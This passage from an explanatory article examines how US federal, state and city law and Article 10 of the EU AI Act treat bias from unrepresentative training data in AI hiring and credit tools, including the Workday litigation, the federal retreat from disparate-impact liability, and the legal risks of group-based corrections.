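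The age claim is the most open to legal challenge. Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that they can't, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A higher court could still overturn her March ruling.

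More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to split it into individual cases and to refuse class actions on the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

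The plaintiffs have also struggled to get evidence about the tools. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 another judge let Workday keep the data from its bias tests secret, because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, which it did not control. After nearly four years, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate or whether their training data was unrepresentative.

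### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case, but federal policy has since reversed. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which seeks to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. It also directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the disparate-impact standard, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

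In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. Knappenberger reports that the office would limit them to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office would also let employers defend a practice merely by showing that it is rational or useful. Few claims about unrepresentative data would succeed under that reading, because sampling mistakes are seldom deliberate.

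The federal personnel agency, OPM, has since removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC also plans to withdraw them and has sent its proposal to the White House for review. If the EEOC withdraws them, the four-fifths rule would lose its official standing there, though courts and employers could still use the calculation.

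An executive order can't repeal a statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions don't bind courts. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep checking for disparate impact. A rejected applicant can still sue under Title VII after filing a complaint with the EEOC. If she wins, a court can order the employer to change the practice, hire her and pay lost wages, but Title VII doesn't allow compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact. She also has to obtain the evidence herself, which the Workday plaintiffs have found difficult.

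### State and city rules

State laws differ on whether discrimination by AI has to be intentional to be illegal. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. An Illinois law that took effect the same day bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever their intent. It also bans them from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected class. California's employment regulations apply disparate-impact rules to automated hiring tools.

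The résumé screener trained on 10 Black employees could therefore break the Illinois law by accident, but would break the Texas law only if someone meant it to discriminate. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

New York City requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools each year. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, race and ethnicity like those used in the four-fifths rule, and the employer publishes a summary. The city sets no minimum ratio. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it would not have tested two of the main claims against Workday.

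### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Their training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must judge whether the data meets these standards given the system's purpose, the people it will affect and where it will operate.

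Developers must examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data. These requirements cover labelling as well as sampling, so a dataset with the right mix of people but unfair labels could still fail to meet them.

The Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative" with a number. Data with the same proportion of each group as the population might be enough for one purpose, while another might require extra examples from a small group. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that should give developers more detail.

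The EU has postponed Article 10, which was due to apply from August 2, 2026. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as toys.

Checking for bias may require information about race, health, religion or sexual orientation, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. (Sex and age are not in this category.) The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such information to detect and correct bias only if that is strictly necessary. They must meet several conditions:

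- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data, protects it with strong security and restricts who can see it.
- Nobody passes the data to another organisation.
- The developer records why it needed the data.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or when the permitted storage period ends if that comes first.

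The last condition could make later checks harder, because the developer may have to collect the information again if the mix of applicants changes after the records are deleted.

### Recording who belongs to which group

To tell whether a dataset under-represents a group, a developer has to record or estimate who belongs to that group. American lenders generally may not ask consumer loan applicants about their race, although most mortgage lenders must ask. Researchers who study credit therefore often have to estimate race, as Blattner and Nelson did.

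Large American employers have long had to report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC. The judge who kept Workday's bias tests secret ordered the company to hand over the reports it had filed. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so she thought the reports could help show whether it knew of any disparities. In December 2026 the EEOC voted to end the reporting requirement, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026).

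When the EEOC (2026) proposed the change, it argued that the reports were inconsistent with equal employment opportunity. An employer that tracks race may be tempted to hire by race to improve its figures. Morrissette (2026) defends the reports in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, arguing that people can easily deny discrimination that nobody measures. For machine learning, Morrissette's argument is the stronger one. A model can still learn proxies for race after the record of race is deleted, and without that record the developer can't find out whether it has. A developer could reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the records away from the people who make hiring decisions.

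### Correcting data by group

A developer who fixes a problem may create a new legal risk. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the earlier blood test example, separate cut-offs for two groups removed every mistake. An employer could not use separate cut-offs for men and women in a hiring test, even if they made the predictions more accurate.

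The law is less clear about changes made during training, such as giving more weight to examples from an underrepresented group. The developer uses group membership to build the model but applies the same model to every applicant. A rejected White applicant could argue that the weighting changed the results because of race. The developer could reply that it had corrected an error before anyone applied.

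The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* gives the developer some support. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it also accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while designing it. Repairing training data before a tool is used looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, though *Ricci* did not involve software.

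The EEOC made group-based corrections riskier in June 2026 by withdrawing its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they followed the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Husch Blackwell notes that older Supreme Court decisions still allow some voluntary programmes.

Opponents of disparate-impact law argue that it gives employers who fear a lawsuit over a statistical gap a reason to close the gap by favouring one group, which is itself discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission gave a similar reason for dropping disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The four-fifths rule does make such favouritism tempting, because an employer can meet it by passing more people from one group without improving the test.

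In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues for keeping the standard because it tests whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Without it, software built on data that leaves out some workers could reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would give those applicants no remedy and developers less reason to look for the problem.

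A developer can avoid most of this conflict by collecting more records from an underrepresented group, replacing a misleading label or dropping an input that has little to do with the job, and then judging every applicant by the same rule. A rejected applicant would have a harder time challenging these changes than separate cut-offs for different groups, especially if the changes also made the tool better at predicting who could do the work.
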